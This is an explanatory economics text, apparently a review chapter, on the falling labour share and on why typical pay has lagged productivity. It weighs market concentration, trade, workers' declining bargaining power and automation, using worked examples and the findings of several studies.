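Other studies disagree. Christian vom Lehn found that rising imports were associated with falling labour shares, even when he used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate changes that began in China. An International Monetary Fund study found that labour's share fell more in industries that used more foreign inputs, but not in industries whose jobs were easiest to move abroad, where offshoring should have had the most effect. Since labour's share also fell in retail and wholesale, direct import competition is unlikely to be the main cause.

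Trade may have mattered more through the prices of raw materials. China's growth probably helped push these prices up in the early 2000s. Grossman and Oberfield describe a study in which the labour share fell by 6.2 points more in an industry facing the average change in the price of imported materials than in one facing no change. This can happen only if firms find it hard to use less of the materials, so that the higher cost comes partly at labour's expense.

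The OECD's *Labour share developments over the past two decades* (2018) combines industry and firm data from many countries and finds some support for all three explanations. Cheaper investment goods and greater participation in global supply chains both lowered labour shares, though the effect of cheaper investment goods was much smaller for highly skilled workers. In countries where the labour share fell, market share moved towards firms with low labour shares, and the labour share also fell among the most productive firms.

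Among those leading firms, the labour share fell mainly because firms with low labour shares joined the group, and less because established leaders cut theirs. The OECD study takes this as a sign of technological dynamism, because firms protected from competition would face no threat from newcomers. The turnover fits Kehrig and Vincent's American evidence, but a firm can also join the leaders because its brand becomes fashionable, which has little to do with technology.

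### Why the explanations add up to too much

Grossman and Oberfield estimate that the published explanations together account for three or four times the actual fall in the labour share. A few of the best-known estimates are enough to pass 100%:

| Explanation | Decline studied | Part explained |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (Autor and colleagues) | US payroll relative to sales, outside finance | 52% |
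| Concentration (Barkai) | US labour share | Most |
| Cheaper capital (Karabarbounis and Neiman) | Global labour share | About half |
| An ageing workforce (Glover and Short) | US labour share since 1980 | 59% |

The last estimate rests on the idea that older workers change jobs less often, so their employers can pay them less relative to what they produce. As with the accounting corrections, the percentages refer to different declines and cannot simply be added. Even so, the studies together explain the same event several times over, so they must overstate the effects of many of the causes.

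Much of the excess comes from counting one cause under several names. Suppose cheaper software lets a retailer manage thousands of shops. The retailer replaces some clerks, takes sales from smaller rivals and earns a higher markup. Different studies could then attribute the fall in the labour share to software, concentration or markups, although all three are part of the same chain of events. Grossman and Oberfield say that technology and market power might well both be responsible.

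Comparisons between industries have a different problem, because they miss effects that all industries share. Suppose industries that make up half the economy adopt a technology that lowers their labour share by 4 points at existing wages. The technology also makes the economy more productive and pushes up wages everywhere, which raises the labour share by 2 points in every industry. The labour share ends up 2 points lower in the adopting industries and 2 points higher in the others, so the national share does not change. A researcher who multiplied the 4-point difference between the two groups by the half of the economy that adopted the technology would wrongly conclude that it had lowered the national share by 2 points.

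In Grossman and Oberfield's model, the offset is complete if the technology acts like an increase in the number of workers and if investors supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed return. In other cases, higher wages offset only part of the effect, or add to it. The elasticity of substitution again determines which, so the disagreement over its value affects far more than the argument about cheaper capital.

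Researchers also look mostly for forces that lowered the labour share, because they want to explain its fall, and give less attention to forces that raised it. If some forces took 8 points off the labour share and others added 3, the first group would account for 160% of the 5-point fall, so a total above 100% is not necessarily an error. But for the total to reach three or four times the fall without double counting, the neglected forces would have to have raised the labour share by two or three times as much as it fell, which is hard to believe.

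Even if concentration is estimated to explain half of the fall, other causes could explain more than half, because the explanations can overlap. Breaking up the largest firms would not necessarily restore half of what labour lost, because if cheap software made those firms large, their smaller successors would still have it.

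## Evidence on workers' bargaining power

A firm that earns more than it needs to cover its costs can give the surplus to its shareholders or share it with its workers. That split can change while output per hour stays the same, so when workers lose bargaining power, their pay can fall behind productivity without any change in technology. There is good evidence that typical American workers have lost bargaining power since the late 1970s, but it is much less certain how much of the fall in the labour share this explains.

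### How bargaining affects pay

Economists often describe the outcome of bargaining with a simple formula:

$$\text{wage} = \text{outside option} + \text{bargaining share} \times \text{surplus per worker}.$$

The outside option is what a worker could expect to earn after leaving, allowing for time out of work. The surplus is what the worker brings in, after materials and a normal return on capital, minus the outside option. Here is an invented firm:

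| | Worker brings in, per hour | Outside option | Bargaining share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $30 | 40% | $38.00 |
| Weaker union | $50 | $30 | 20% | $34.00 |
| Higher unemployment | $50 | $25 | 40% | $35.00 |
| This firm becomes 10% more productive | $55 | $30 | 40% | $40.00 |
| Every firm becomes 10% more productive | $55 | $33 | 40% | $41.80 |

Unions and labour law mostly affect the bargaining share, while unemployment and offers from other employers affect the outside option. Firms without a union may also pay more than they have to, either to discourage staff from forming one or because better-paid people work harder. Under perfect competition there is no surplus to share, so a worker earns the same however well the employer is doing.

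When productivity rises by 10% at only one firm, pay there rises by 5%. When it rises by 10% at every firm, wages elsewhere rise too, which improves workers' outside options, and pay rises by the full 10%. A weak link between pay and productivity at individual firms is therefore compatible with a strong one across the economy. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) use this distinction to argue that rent sharing has weakened, even though their 2017 regressions found that national productivity growth still raises pay.

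A single drop in workers' bargaining share lowers their pay only once, so bargaining power can explain a gap between productivity and pay that widened for four decades only if it kept falling.

### Unions, the minimum wage and unemployment

In 1950 General Motors and the United Auto Workers signed a five-year contract, nicknamed the Treaty of Detroit, that raised wages every year to reflect productivity growth and adjusted them for consumer prices. Other firms, including some without unions, matched the raises set by such contracts. Union membership among private-sector workers peaked at around a third in the 1950s, then fell to 24% by 1973 and 6% by 2019.

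Union organising in new workplaces almost stopped. *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality* (Mishel and Bivens, 2021) reports that about 1% of workers a year voted on forming a union in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with 0.1% in the early 2000s. The proportion of non-union workers who said they would vote for a union rose from about a third in 1977 to 48% in 2017, so lack of interest does not seem to be the reason for the decline. Employers were charged with breaking federal law in 41.5% of the union election campaigns of 2016 and 2017.

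Mishel and Bivens estimate that union decline lowered the median wage by 7.9% between 1979 and 2017. They use a model by Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd that includes the effect on non-union workers, whose employers had less reason to match union pay. The loss was larger for men, at 11.6%, because more of them had been in unions.

Inflation eroded the value of the minimum wage, mostly between 1979 and 1987, and this took 16.7 percentage points off the growth of the 10th-percentile wage by 2017. That wage fell by 2.1%, but would have risen without that erosion. Mishel and Bivens find no effect on the median wage, so the minimum wage cannot explain why pay in the middle fell behind productivity.

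From 1949 to 1979, unemployment averaged half a percentage point below the rate thought to keep inflation stable. It was mostly above that rate from 1979 to 2017, when it averaged 6.3%. Mishel and Bivens estimate that if unemployment had averaged 5.5% in the later period, the median wage would have been 10.0% higher by 2017.

This estimate is probably too high. It assumes that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers median pay by about 0.4% for every year it lasts, and that workers never regain the loss. Over 38 years, 0.8 points of extra unemployment would then lower pay by 12%. The final estimate is 10% because wages have responded less to unemployment since 2008. In the bargaining formula, by contrast, unemployment lowers pay only while it weakens workers' outside option. Because the losses accumulate, the estimate is also very sensitive to the target unemployment rate. With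 a target of 5.0% instead of 5.5%, the estimated loss is 18.3%.

### The policy explanation

The Economic Policy Institute, where Mishel and Bivens did this work, attributes the gap between productivity and typical pay to political choices. It argues that from the late 1970s policymakers tolerated excess unemployment, raised the minimum wage less often, did not update labour law to keep up with employers' tactics, cut taxes on top incomes and deregulated industries such as trucking and airlines.

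Mishel and Bivens cite estimates that American employers can pay workers 20% to 50% less than their marginal product because few people quit over modest differences in pay. Evidence on whether this power has grown is mixed. Mishel and Bivens argue that unions, low unemployment and the minimum wage stopped restraining it, not that the power itself grew.

They measure a gap of 43 percentage points for 1979–2017, because net productivity grew 56% and median compensation grew 13%, with both adjusted for consumer prices. Then they add up the causes they can measure:

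| Cause | Effect on the median wage by 2017 | Share of the gap, by their method |
|---|---|---|
| Excess unemployment | 10.0% | 23% |
| Union decline | 7.9% | 18% |
| Globalisation | 5.6% | 13% |
| Subcontracting, dominant buyers, non-compete clauses, weaker overtime rules and misclassified workers | 9.2% | 21% |
| Total | 32.7% | 76% |

The last column understates how much of the gap these estimates explain, because the gap is measured in points of 1979 pay while the effects are percentages of 2017 pay. Median pay would have had to rise 38% in 2017 to catch up with productivity. Compounding all the effects gives 37%, so the estimates, taken at face value, explain almost the whole gap.

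Together, the estimates leave almost no room for other causes, which is a reason to doubt some of them. The unemployment figure depends on losses never fading, and the globalisation figure comes from a study of workers without a four-year degree. Mishel and Bivens accept that their figures for subcontracting and dominant buyers probably count some of the same effect twice. They also assign no effect to automation since 1995 and do not estimate its effect before then.

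### How Stansbury and Summers measure lost rents

Stansbury and Summers estimate labour rents, the amount workers receive above what they could get elsewhere, and how these rents have changed. Using a large household survey, they compare people with similar education, occupations and locations to measure how much more union members, workers in high-paying industries and employees of large firms earn.

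For unions, let $u$ be the fraction of workers covered by a union contract and $p$ the extra pay that coverage brings. Then

$$\text{union rents} = \text{total compensation} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + u\,p}\right).$$

If unions cover 20% of workers and raise their pay by 23%, the extra pay (union rents) is 4.4% of all workers' compensation. That share shrinks when either union coverage or the pay premium falls, and both fell. The premium dropped from about 23% in 1982 to 16% in 2019.

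The calculations for industries and large firms are similar, but Stansbury and Summers count only half of the extra pay as rents. The rest may reflect more capable workers or unpleasant working conditions. They chose half because pay differences between industries were half as large when they followed the same people over time.

By this measure, labour rents fell from 11.7% of nonfinancial corporations' net value added in 1982 to 5.9% in 2016. Over the same years labour's share of that value added fell by 4.4 percentage points, so the loss of rents is large enough to explain the entire fall. Most of the loss happened within industries, and the move from factory jobs to services contributed little.

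Shareholders seem to have gained much of what workers lost. In 29 industries, which account for 73% of the decline in labour rents since 1987, returns to capital rose as labour rents fell. If tougher competition had eliminated the surplus that workers and shareholders divide, returns to capital should have fallen too.

Between 1997 and 2012, the average industry's labour share fell by 5.2 points. Stansbury and Summers associate falling rents with a 4.3-point drop and rising concentration with a 0.5-point drop.

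That comparison is not quite fair, because an industry's wages help determine both its measured rents and its labour share. Anything that lowers its pay relative to other industries, including automation, therefore tends to reduce both. The economist Daron Acemoglu raised this objection when Stansbury and Summers presented the paper.

National data cannot show whether markups rose or workers' bargaining power fell either. Stansbury and Summers took an existing model of the American economy in which firms' average markup had risen from 8% to 15%. They held the markup at 15% and instead let workers' share of pure profits fall from 44% to 2%. This version fitted the data as well as the original.

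### Who lost, and who gained

In a published comment on the paper, Steven Davis accepts that rents fell for most workers but not that total labour rents fell. The survey caps the earnings it records for the highest-paid people, and many of them do not answer. The top tenth of earners received about 42% of all wages in 2016, roughly 10 percentage points more than in 1980. If executives and bankers gained what other employees lost, typical pay would fall behind while the labour share stayed the same.

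Another commentator, Christina Patterson, points to outsourcing. Fewer than 10% of security guards worked for business-services companies in 1970, compared with 35% in 2015. A guard employed by a profitable manufacturer might share in its surplus, but one employed by a contractor with thin margins has little to bargain over. In the formula, the surplus per worker has fallen, so a larger bargaining share would raise the guard's pay only slightly.

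Tax records fit this account. Between 1980 and 2013, differences in what firms paid comparable workers hardly narrowed, but highly paid workers increasingly worked at high-paying firms. Low-paid workers may have lost rents mainly because they no longer work for the firms that share them.

At the presentation, Mankiw questioned whether the decline in workers' power is a problem. He argued that this power is a form of monopoly, so its decline may mean that labour markets have become more competitive, and that governments could deal with inequality through taxes. Even if he is right, the decline could still be the reason pay fell relative to productivity.

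### Do firms share their gains?

Studies of individual firms test the formula more directly. David Card, Ana Rute Cardoso, Jörg Heining and Patrick Kline (2018) reviewed this research in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*. Most of the studies they cover follow workers and their employers over time, so that higher pay from hiring better workers is not mistaken for profit sharing. Pay typically rises by 0.5% to 1.5% when a firm's value added per worker rises by 10%, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.15.

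These elasticities may be too low, because value added fluctuates from year to year and firms have little reason to raise wages for a gain that may not last. *Who Profits from Patents?*, by Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar (2019), studies patents as a more lasting source of gains. It compares American firms whose patent applications the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose applications it initially rejected. A valuable patent raised both productivity and pay, and workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus.

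The patent study has the most convincing design because it compares firms that all applied for patents, only some of which the patent office granted. It also shows how unequal rent sharing can be, since the gains went mainly to employees in the top half of the firm's pay distribution. Innovative firms may be unusual, however, because their experienced staff are hard to replace.

Neither result shows whether rent sharing has declined. Brian Bell, Pawel Bukowski and Stephen Machin studied that question in about 300 of the largest listed British companies over 35 years. They found that firms shared much less of their profits with workers after 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s. They also found that the link between profits and pay had weakened in American manufacturing industries.

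Stansbury and Summers reach a similar conclusion using value added instead of profits from the same American database of 473 manufacturing industries. Between 1958 and 2011, a 10% rise in an industry's value added per worker was associated with a rise of about 2.5% in its pay. The link was about half as strong in 2000–2011 as in the 1960s and 1970s. The estimate for an industry should be higher than for a single firm, since raises at competing firms improve workers' outside options. These industry comparisons are weaker evidence of causation than the patent study, but the British and American data show a change in the same direction.

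### Does the timing fit?

If lost bargaining power caused the fall in the labour share, the two should have happened at about the same time. The labour share fell mainly after 2000, but almost half of the loss of rents had happened by 1996. The table compares Stansbury and Summers's estimates with the Economic Policy Institute's index for the first quarter of each year.

| Year | Labour rents, share of net value added | Typical pay relative to productivity (1948 = 100) |
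|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 11.7% | 87 |
| 1986 | 11.7% | 80 |
| 1996 | 8.9% | 73 |
| 2006 | 6.2% | 66 |
| 2016 | 5.9% | 65 |

The decline in workers' rents fits the record of typical pay much better. From 1986 on, both columns fell by similar amounts in each of the first two decades and hardly moved in the third. In the early 1980s, however, typical pay fell sharply behind productivity while measured rents held steady. Five dates are also too few to prove much, especially when both series trend downwards.

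The labour share could have held up until 2000 if better-paid employees at first received most of what typical workers lost, as Davis suggests, and shareholders received more of it later. The shortage of workers in the late 1990s also raised the labour share for a time. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that weaker bargaining power alone does not explain why the labour share began to fall when it did.

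The years after 2006 are harder to explain, because measured rents barely fell while the labour share kept dropping. The method would miss a fall in rents common to all firms, such as one caused by shareholders everywhere demanding lower labour costs. The estimates also stop in 2016, so they cannot account for the further fall in the labour share since 2020, which continued even when jobs were plentiful.

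### Evidence from 22 countries

Paternesi Meloni and Stirati's *What has driven the delinking of wages from productivity?* (2021) looks for the effects of bargaining power on pay in 22 high-income countries between 1970 and 2018. It relates growth in average real pay per worker to productivity growth, unemployment, union membership, job protection and trade. The regressions control for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year.

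Using five-year averages, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with about 0.6 points of extra pay growth. In annual data the coefficient was 0.38 for the whole period but only 0.14 from 1999. They then calculated how much the average long-run change in each influence, taken alone, may have slowed pay:

| Influence | Change | Effect on pay growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | From 3–4% in the 1970s to about 7% after 2000 | −0.55 points |
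| Union membership | From 45% to 30% of employees | −0.45 points |
| Trade (exports plus imports) | From 40% to 102% of GDP | −0.3 points |
| Job protection | From 2.4 to 2.0 on an index | −0.2 points |

These estimated effects add up to 1.5 points a year, too much for all of them to be right. The labour share in G20 countries fell by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1980 and the late 2000s, according to an OECD estimate cited by Paternesi Meloni and Stirati. With a labour share of around 65%, that means average pay grew roughly 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity. Unions weakened as trade grew and unemployment rose, so each estimate probably includes part of the others' effects.

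The calculation also assumes that low union membership slows pay growth for as long as membership stays low. But in the bargaining formula, a fall in membership lowers the level of pay, and growth should recover once membership stops falling. Earlier studies disagree about how much labour market institutions affect the labour share. The International Monetary Fund found no significant effect, while another study attributed about a tenth of the labour share's decline to weaker job protection.

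Unemployment provides another test. Stansbury and Summers argue that when workers have less power, unemployment can fall further before wages and prices start rising quickly. That fits the United States from May 2018 to February 2020, when unemployment was at or below 4% and inflation stayed low. Paternesi Meloni and Stirati object that many European countries also weakened workers' protections without getting lower unemployment. They argue instead that weak demand kept unemployment high, and that high unemployment reduced workers' power.

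### Did trade and technology weaken the unions?

If imports and machines caused the decline of unions, workers' loss of bargaining power would be one way that trade and technology affected wages, not a separate cause. Imports and machines clearly played some part in that decline. Production workers in manufacturing, a heavily unionised group, fell from 16.3% of American employees outside farming in 1977 to 6% in 2016. Davis calculates that this shift alone accounts for 17% to 25% of the fall in private-sector union membership. Mishel and Bivens cite a similar estimate of 15% to 20%.

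They disagree about the rest. Davis argues that foreign competition also reduced the profits unions could bargain for, which made joining one less worthwhile. Cameras and vehicle trackers may have mattered too, because an employer who can watch staff closely has less need to pay extra for effort.

Stansbury and Summers point out that union membership fell by almost the same proportion in construction, retail, transport and manufacturing between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. Finished buildings can't be imported, so foreign competition cannot directly explain the decline among construction workers. Membership also fell faster in the United States than in most other rich countries, which had access to the same technology and faced similar competition. Law and employers' tactics are the more likely explanation for most of the decline.

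Stansbury and Summers found that, among 18 manufacturing industries between 1989 and 2007, labour rents fell most where imports from low-wage countries grew least. This is the opposite of what we would expect if trade had reduced those rents. But their data begin too late to cover the 1970s and 1980s, when American makers of durable goods faced competition from other rich countries. Other researchers have found that this earlier competition did destroy rents, in the same years that typical pay began to fall behind.

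## How automation can raise output more than wages, and how much of the record it explains

Cheaper machinery lowers labour's share of income only if firms can easily replace workers with it, and most estimates of the elasticity of substitution suggest that they can't. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, automation can lower the share whatever the elasticity. Their paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) distinguishes machines that get better at work they already do, such as a faster crane that builders still have to work alongside, from machines that take over work people used to do, such as a welding robot.

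### Tasks, machines and new work

The model treats production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt involves design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also accounting, transport and sales. Machines can do some of these tasks, and firms use machines wherever they are cheaper than people.

Automation lets machines do a task that only people could do before, which affects demand for labour in two opposite ways. Workers lose the task and the pay that went with it (the displacement effect). But the firm's costs fall, so it can sell more, or its customers have money left to spend elsewhere. That raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect).

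Technology also creates new kinds of work, such as app development or computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. When machines displaced farm workers in the 19th century, factories and offices were hiring machinists, repairmen and clerks. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

In the simplest version, the tasks lie along a line from $N-1$ to $N$, with the newest at the top. Machines do those up to a point $I$, and people do the rest. If each task takes a fixed share of spending, then

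$$\text{labour share} = N - I.$$

When $N$ is 1 and $I$ is 0.40, labour's share is 60%. Automation that raises $I$ to 0.44 cuts the share to 56%. New tasks that raise $N$ to 1.04 then restore it to 60%, because the oldest tasks, which machines already did, drop out of production. On this account, the stable labour share that surprised Keynes was a balance between automation and new tasks, and such a balance need not last.

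Spending on each task need not be fixed. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the field, gives a more general formula for a firm or industry. With one type of worker and wages held constant, it reduces to

$$\Delta \ln(\text{labour share}) \approx -d + (1-\lambda)\,s\,d\,\pi,$$

where $d$ is the fraction of labour's tasks that machines take over, $s$ is the initial labour share, $\pi$ is the proportional cost saving on those tasks, and $\lambda$ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The second term is there because automated tasks become cheaper. If tasks are poor substitutes, firms then spend less on them, which raises labour's share a little.

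Suppose machines take over 10% of labour's tasks and do them 30% more cheaply, the labour share is 60%, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The first term lowers the labour share by 10% and the second raises it by 0.9%, for a net fall of about 9%. The first term is always larger, so automation lowers an industry's labour share even when capital and labour are poor substitutes overall.

### A large saving and a small one

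For the wage of a group of workers $g$, Restrepo's formula is

$$\Delta \ln w_g = \sum_j \theta_{gj}\left(\Delta \ln Q + x_j - d_j\right).$$

Here $Q$ is output, $d_j$ is the fraction of group $j$'s tasks lost to machines, and $x_j$ is the effect of shifts in spending towards industries that employ more or less of that group. The weights $\theta_{gj}$ account for competition between groups. For example, when clerks lose tasks to software, some apply for jobs in shops, and shop wages fall too.

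If workers cannot switch tasks, hours are constant, spending on each task is a fixed share and the mix of industries does not change, this becomes

$$\frac{\text{new wage}}{\text{old wage}} = \frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} \times (1 - d_g).$$

In a hypothetical economy, clerks and factory workers earn 40% of all income and other workers earn 20%. The remaining 40% pays for machines and software, which firms can buy in any quantity at a fixed price. A new system then takes over a tenth of the clerks' and factory workers' tasks. Those tasks then cost 5% less in one version of the example and 60% less in the other.

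| | 5% saving | 60% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +7.4% | +14.2% |
| Wage of clerks and factory workers | −3.3% | +2.8% |
| Wage of other workers | +7.4% | +14.2% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +6.6% |
| Labour share | 60% to 56% | 60% to 56% |

Clerks and factory workers keep 90% of their tasks. With the small saving, their wage falls to 96.7% of what it was (0.9 × 1.074). With the large saving, output grows enough to raise their wage despite the lost tasks. Other workers lose no tasks, so their pay rises with output in both cases.

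Output rises 7.4%, even though the system saves only 5% on tasks that made up 4% of costs, because firms now use 18% more machinery and software per hour of work. Almost all of the extra output goes to pay for that capital. Once the full cost of capital is subtracted, output per hour rises by just 0.2%, the same as the average wage. Net productivity would show only part of this difference, since it deducts wear and obsolescence but not the return to investors.

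When automation saves only a little, it mostly shifts pay from one group of workers to another. If the median earner is a clerk or a factory worker, median pay falls while productivity rises and average pay barely changes.

A group's wage falls in this model only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost saving is small. If people could move freely, everyone's wage would rise, though only slightly in the first case. The results also depend on machines being available at a fixed cost, which means that workers as a group receive the whole saving. If machines were scarce, their owners could keep part of the saving, and even the average wage might fall.

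Acemoglu and Restrepo expect the worst outcomes for workers when "so-so" technologies, machines that are only marginally better than the workers they replace, take over jobs where wages were already low. A self-checkout that saves a supermarket very little can displace as many cashiers as one that saves it a lot, so automation could widen the gap between pay and productivity even in years when productivity growth is slow.

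### Displacement and new tasks since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 article uses the model to explain growth in the American wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour. Because the wage bill equals output times the labour share, they can split its growth into parts. One part comes from productivity, another from activity moving between industries with different labour shares, and a third from firms spending more or less on tasks done by workers as relative prices change. They attribute any remaining change in an industry's labour share to a change in which tasks people do.

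From 1947 to 1987 the wage bill per head of population grew 2.5% a year. Automation displaced labour about as much as new tasks added work for it, according to *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Labour's share of income did not change significantly in manufacturing, services, construction or farming, and it fell slightly in mining and transport.

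The wage bill per person grew only 1.33% a year from 1987 to 2017, with almost no growth after 2000. If it had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have been about 41% higher by 2017. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slowdown to slower productivity growth, fewer new tasks, and stronger displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing.

The wage bill rises with employment as well as pay, so it can't directly show how much the slowdown affected hourly pay.

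Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves raise a puzzle about this result. If automation sped up, productivity should have grown faster than it did. So-so technologies explain only part of the weakness, since output per hour in the invented economy rises by 7.4% even when the saving is small. Other sources of productivity growth must have slowed at the same time.

### The wage structure since 1980

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021; final version 2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, studied the distribution of pay rather than total pay. They divided American workers into 500 groups by gender, age, education, race and birthplace, and estimated the share of its tasks each group had lost to automation.

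Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how much each of 49 industries increased its use of industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, such as cash machines, between 1987 and 2016. These increases accounted for half of the fall in labour's share across industries. The two economists counted only that half as displacement, then assigned it to groups of workers according to how much each group specialised in the industry's routine jobs.

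Suppose an industry's labour share fell by 20%, and its new equipment and software predict a fall of 9%. If people in routine jobs earned 60% of the industry's pay and bore all of that 9% fall, they lost 15% of their tasks (9 / 0.6). The rest of the 20% fall does not count as automation.

By this method, workers at the bottom and in the middle of the wage distribution have lost 20% to 30% of their tasks since 1980, while those with a postgraduate degree have lost almost none. Restrepo reports that when a group lost an additional 10% of its tasks, its wage fell by 15% relative to other groups and its employment rate fell by 4.4 percentage points.

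In the invented economy, the same loss lowers relative pay by only 10%. The drop can be larger in the model if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because the value of each remaining task then falls faster as displaced workers move into it.

Differences in lost tasks explain about half of the variation in wage changes across the 500 groups. A fuller calculation that allows for competition between groups and shifts between industries also gives about half. Automation raised wages overall by an estimated 6% between 1980 and 2016, or less than 0.2% a year. On these estimates, the American record looks much more like the column with the small saving than the column with the large one.

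The estimate covers only differences between groups, so it does not show that automation caused half of the gap between productivity and typical pay. A hedge fund manager and a schoolteacher can belong to the same group. Much of the growth in American pay inequality came from the top 1% of earners, and dividing people by age and education captures little of it. The estimate also leaves out changes in consumer prices relative to output prices, which contributed to the gap.

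### Productivity growth and the labour share across countries

In *Is Automation Labor Share-Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) measured automation independently of the labour share. They used four decades of industry data from several countries to track total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. They counted a change in productivity as automation only if the same industry showed it across countries. If productivity in chemicals jumps in many countries at once, new technology is a more likely cause than a change in one country's labour law.

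Industries with faster productivity growth employed fewer people, but other industries made up for the lost jobs. Industries that bought from the faster-growing ones expanded, and higher incomes raised demand across the economy. Labour's share of income also fell in the faster-growing industries, and no rise elsewhere offset the fall. Cheaper steel, for example, may help a carmaker sell more cars and hire more people, but it gives the carmaker no reason to pay out a larger share of its income as wages.

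These effects account for a substantial part of the fall in the labour share over three decades, but they do not explain why it fell faster in the 2000s. This is a serious gap for the United States, because average pay there began to lag behind productivity only around 2000.

In the conference draft of the study, Autor and Salomons found that productivity growth did not lower the labour share in the 1970s but did so increasingly afterwards, mainly because wages responded less. They interpret this as a change in the kind of technology. It could equally result from workers losing bargaining power.

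Total factor productivity is also a loose measure of automation, because it rises for other reasons, such as managers organising work better or firms adopting a more efficient engine. The results are evidence that productivity growth in general became less favourable to labour, but weaker evidence that automation was the reason.

### Inferring automation from the labour share

The 2019 accounting has the opposite weakness, because it infers lost tasks from the labour share and so can count other causes of a falling share as automation. Suppose a firm with a labour share of 60% gains the power to raise its prices by 11%, while its output and wage bill stay the same. Ignoring materials, its labour share drops to 54%. The accounting would record that workers had lost about a tenth of their tasks, even though the firm had bought no machines. Weaker unions or moving assembly work abroad could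 produce a similar error. The model assumes competitive labour markets in which no worker earns rents, so it does not account separately for a loss of bargaining power.

The labour share also captures only the net effect of automation and new tasks. An industry that automates 5% of its workers' tasks and creates new ones worth 4% shows almost the same change in labour share as one that automates 1% and creates none. The data for 1947 to 1987 therefore support the finding that the two effects cancelled out, but the estimated size of each depends on how the calculation separates them.

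In response, Acemoglu and Restrepo cite their 2019 finding that independent measures of automation and new tasks in each industry supported their estimates. The later study counts only the part of the fall that equipment and software predict. That relationship remains when they control for changes in markups, sales concentration and union membership. They conclude that their measure captures automation and, to a lesser degree, offshoring, and that market power and union decline did not play a major role in American wage inequality.

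These controls answer the simplest version of the criticism. But automation can appear as a higher markup in the usual estimates, so controlling for markups may also remove some of the effect of automation. Industries that bought more software may also have changed in other ways that lowered labour's share.

Restrepo argues that markups cannot be the main cause because most of the American decline took place in manufacturing, where concentration and estimated markups rose least. This is a good argument against markups as an explanation for the decline across the whole economy, but it is weaker for manufacturing, where the rise in markups that Autor and colleagues estimate could explain a large part of the decline.

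Another objection is that automation should be available to every firm, yet the typical firm's labour share has not fallen. Joachim Hubmer and Restrepo answer with a model in which automating a task has a fixed cost. Suppose a system costs $1 million a year and saves 5% of the wage bill. It would save $5 million at a firm with a wage bill of $100 million, but only $100,000 at a firm with a wage bill of $2 million. Large firms therefore automate and grow, while most firms carry on as before.

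The fixed cost explains the overall pattern well, but it fits less well with Kehrig and Vincent's short-lived "shooting stars". A factory that had automated would normally keep its machines for more than five years, and its lower costs would let it cut prices instead of raising them.

Restrepo accepts Grossman and Oberfield's point that higher wages across the economy can change automation's effect on the national labour share. He expects the change to be small, since the estimated wage gain is only 6% and automation seems to have moved little activity between industries.

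Some evidence on investment seems to contradict the model. Curtis and colleagues found that American firms that received tax breaks for buying equipment between 2001 and 2011 hired more people, and their labour share did not fall. Hirvonen and colleagues found similar results for subsidised machinery in Finland. Restrepo responds that these firms were probably buying more of the machines they already used, or machines for making new products, neither of which takes tasks away from workers.

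The distinction is reasonable, and the Finnish programme did pay for machinery to make new products. But it could make the theory impossible to refute if researchers call an investment automation only when labour's share falls. Restrepo's own plan for better measurement comes close to doing this. It starts with independent evidence of what a technology does, such as patents or engineering accounts, but then confirms that the technology is automation by checking that labour's share fell where firms adopted it. Records of which tasks people and machines perform inside a factory would avoid the problem, but they exist for only a few industries.

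Restrepo also accepts that existing research does not clearly show what share of tasks machines have taken over in the past ten years, or whether automation has sped up since the 1980s. The 2019 accounting depends on such an acceleration, and *A Task Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) still links the decline in the labour share to faster automation and slower progress in technologies that complement workers. The evidence that automation lowered the relative pay of people in routine jobs is considerably stronger than the evidence that a change in its pace explains when the labour share fell.

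## What studies of robots, software and AI show about who gains

A falling labour share can have many causes besides automation, so some economists measure automation directly by counting machines. Industrial robots are the easiest to count because the International Federation of Robotics surveys their suppliers every year. The federation defines them as machines that work without an operator and that firms can reprogram for different manual jobs, which includes welding arms but not looms.

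Most studies find that robots hurt the workers who compete with them, but their results for average pay differ. Research on AI has found little effect on pay so far, although fewer young people seem to be getting jobs in some of the occupations where AI is most useful.

### Robots in American regions

Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, the areas within which people typically both live and work. The robot counts are by industry and not by place, so they predicted each zone's exposure from its mix of industries:

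$$\text{exposure}_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci}\, r_i,$$

where $\ell_{ci}$ is industry $i$'s share of employment in zone $c$, and $r_i$ is the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers, adjusted for its growth. If a fifth of a zone's workers make cars, carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, the zone's exposure is 4 robots per thousand workers.

A wage dispute or a local recession may affect workers and also lead factories to buy robots. To separate the effect of robots from the effects of such events, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted American robot use from the same industries' purchases in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead in robotics. Local events in the United States cannot explain those European purchases.

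"Robots and Jobs", by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, found that one more robot per thousand workers in a US commuting zone lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to zones with no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six jobs. Little more than a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost income.

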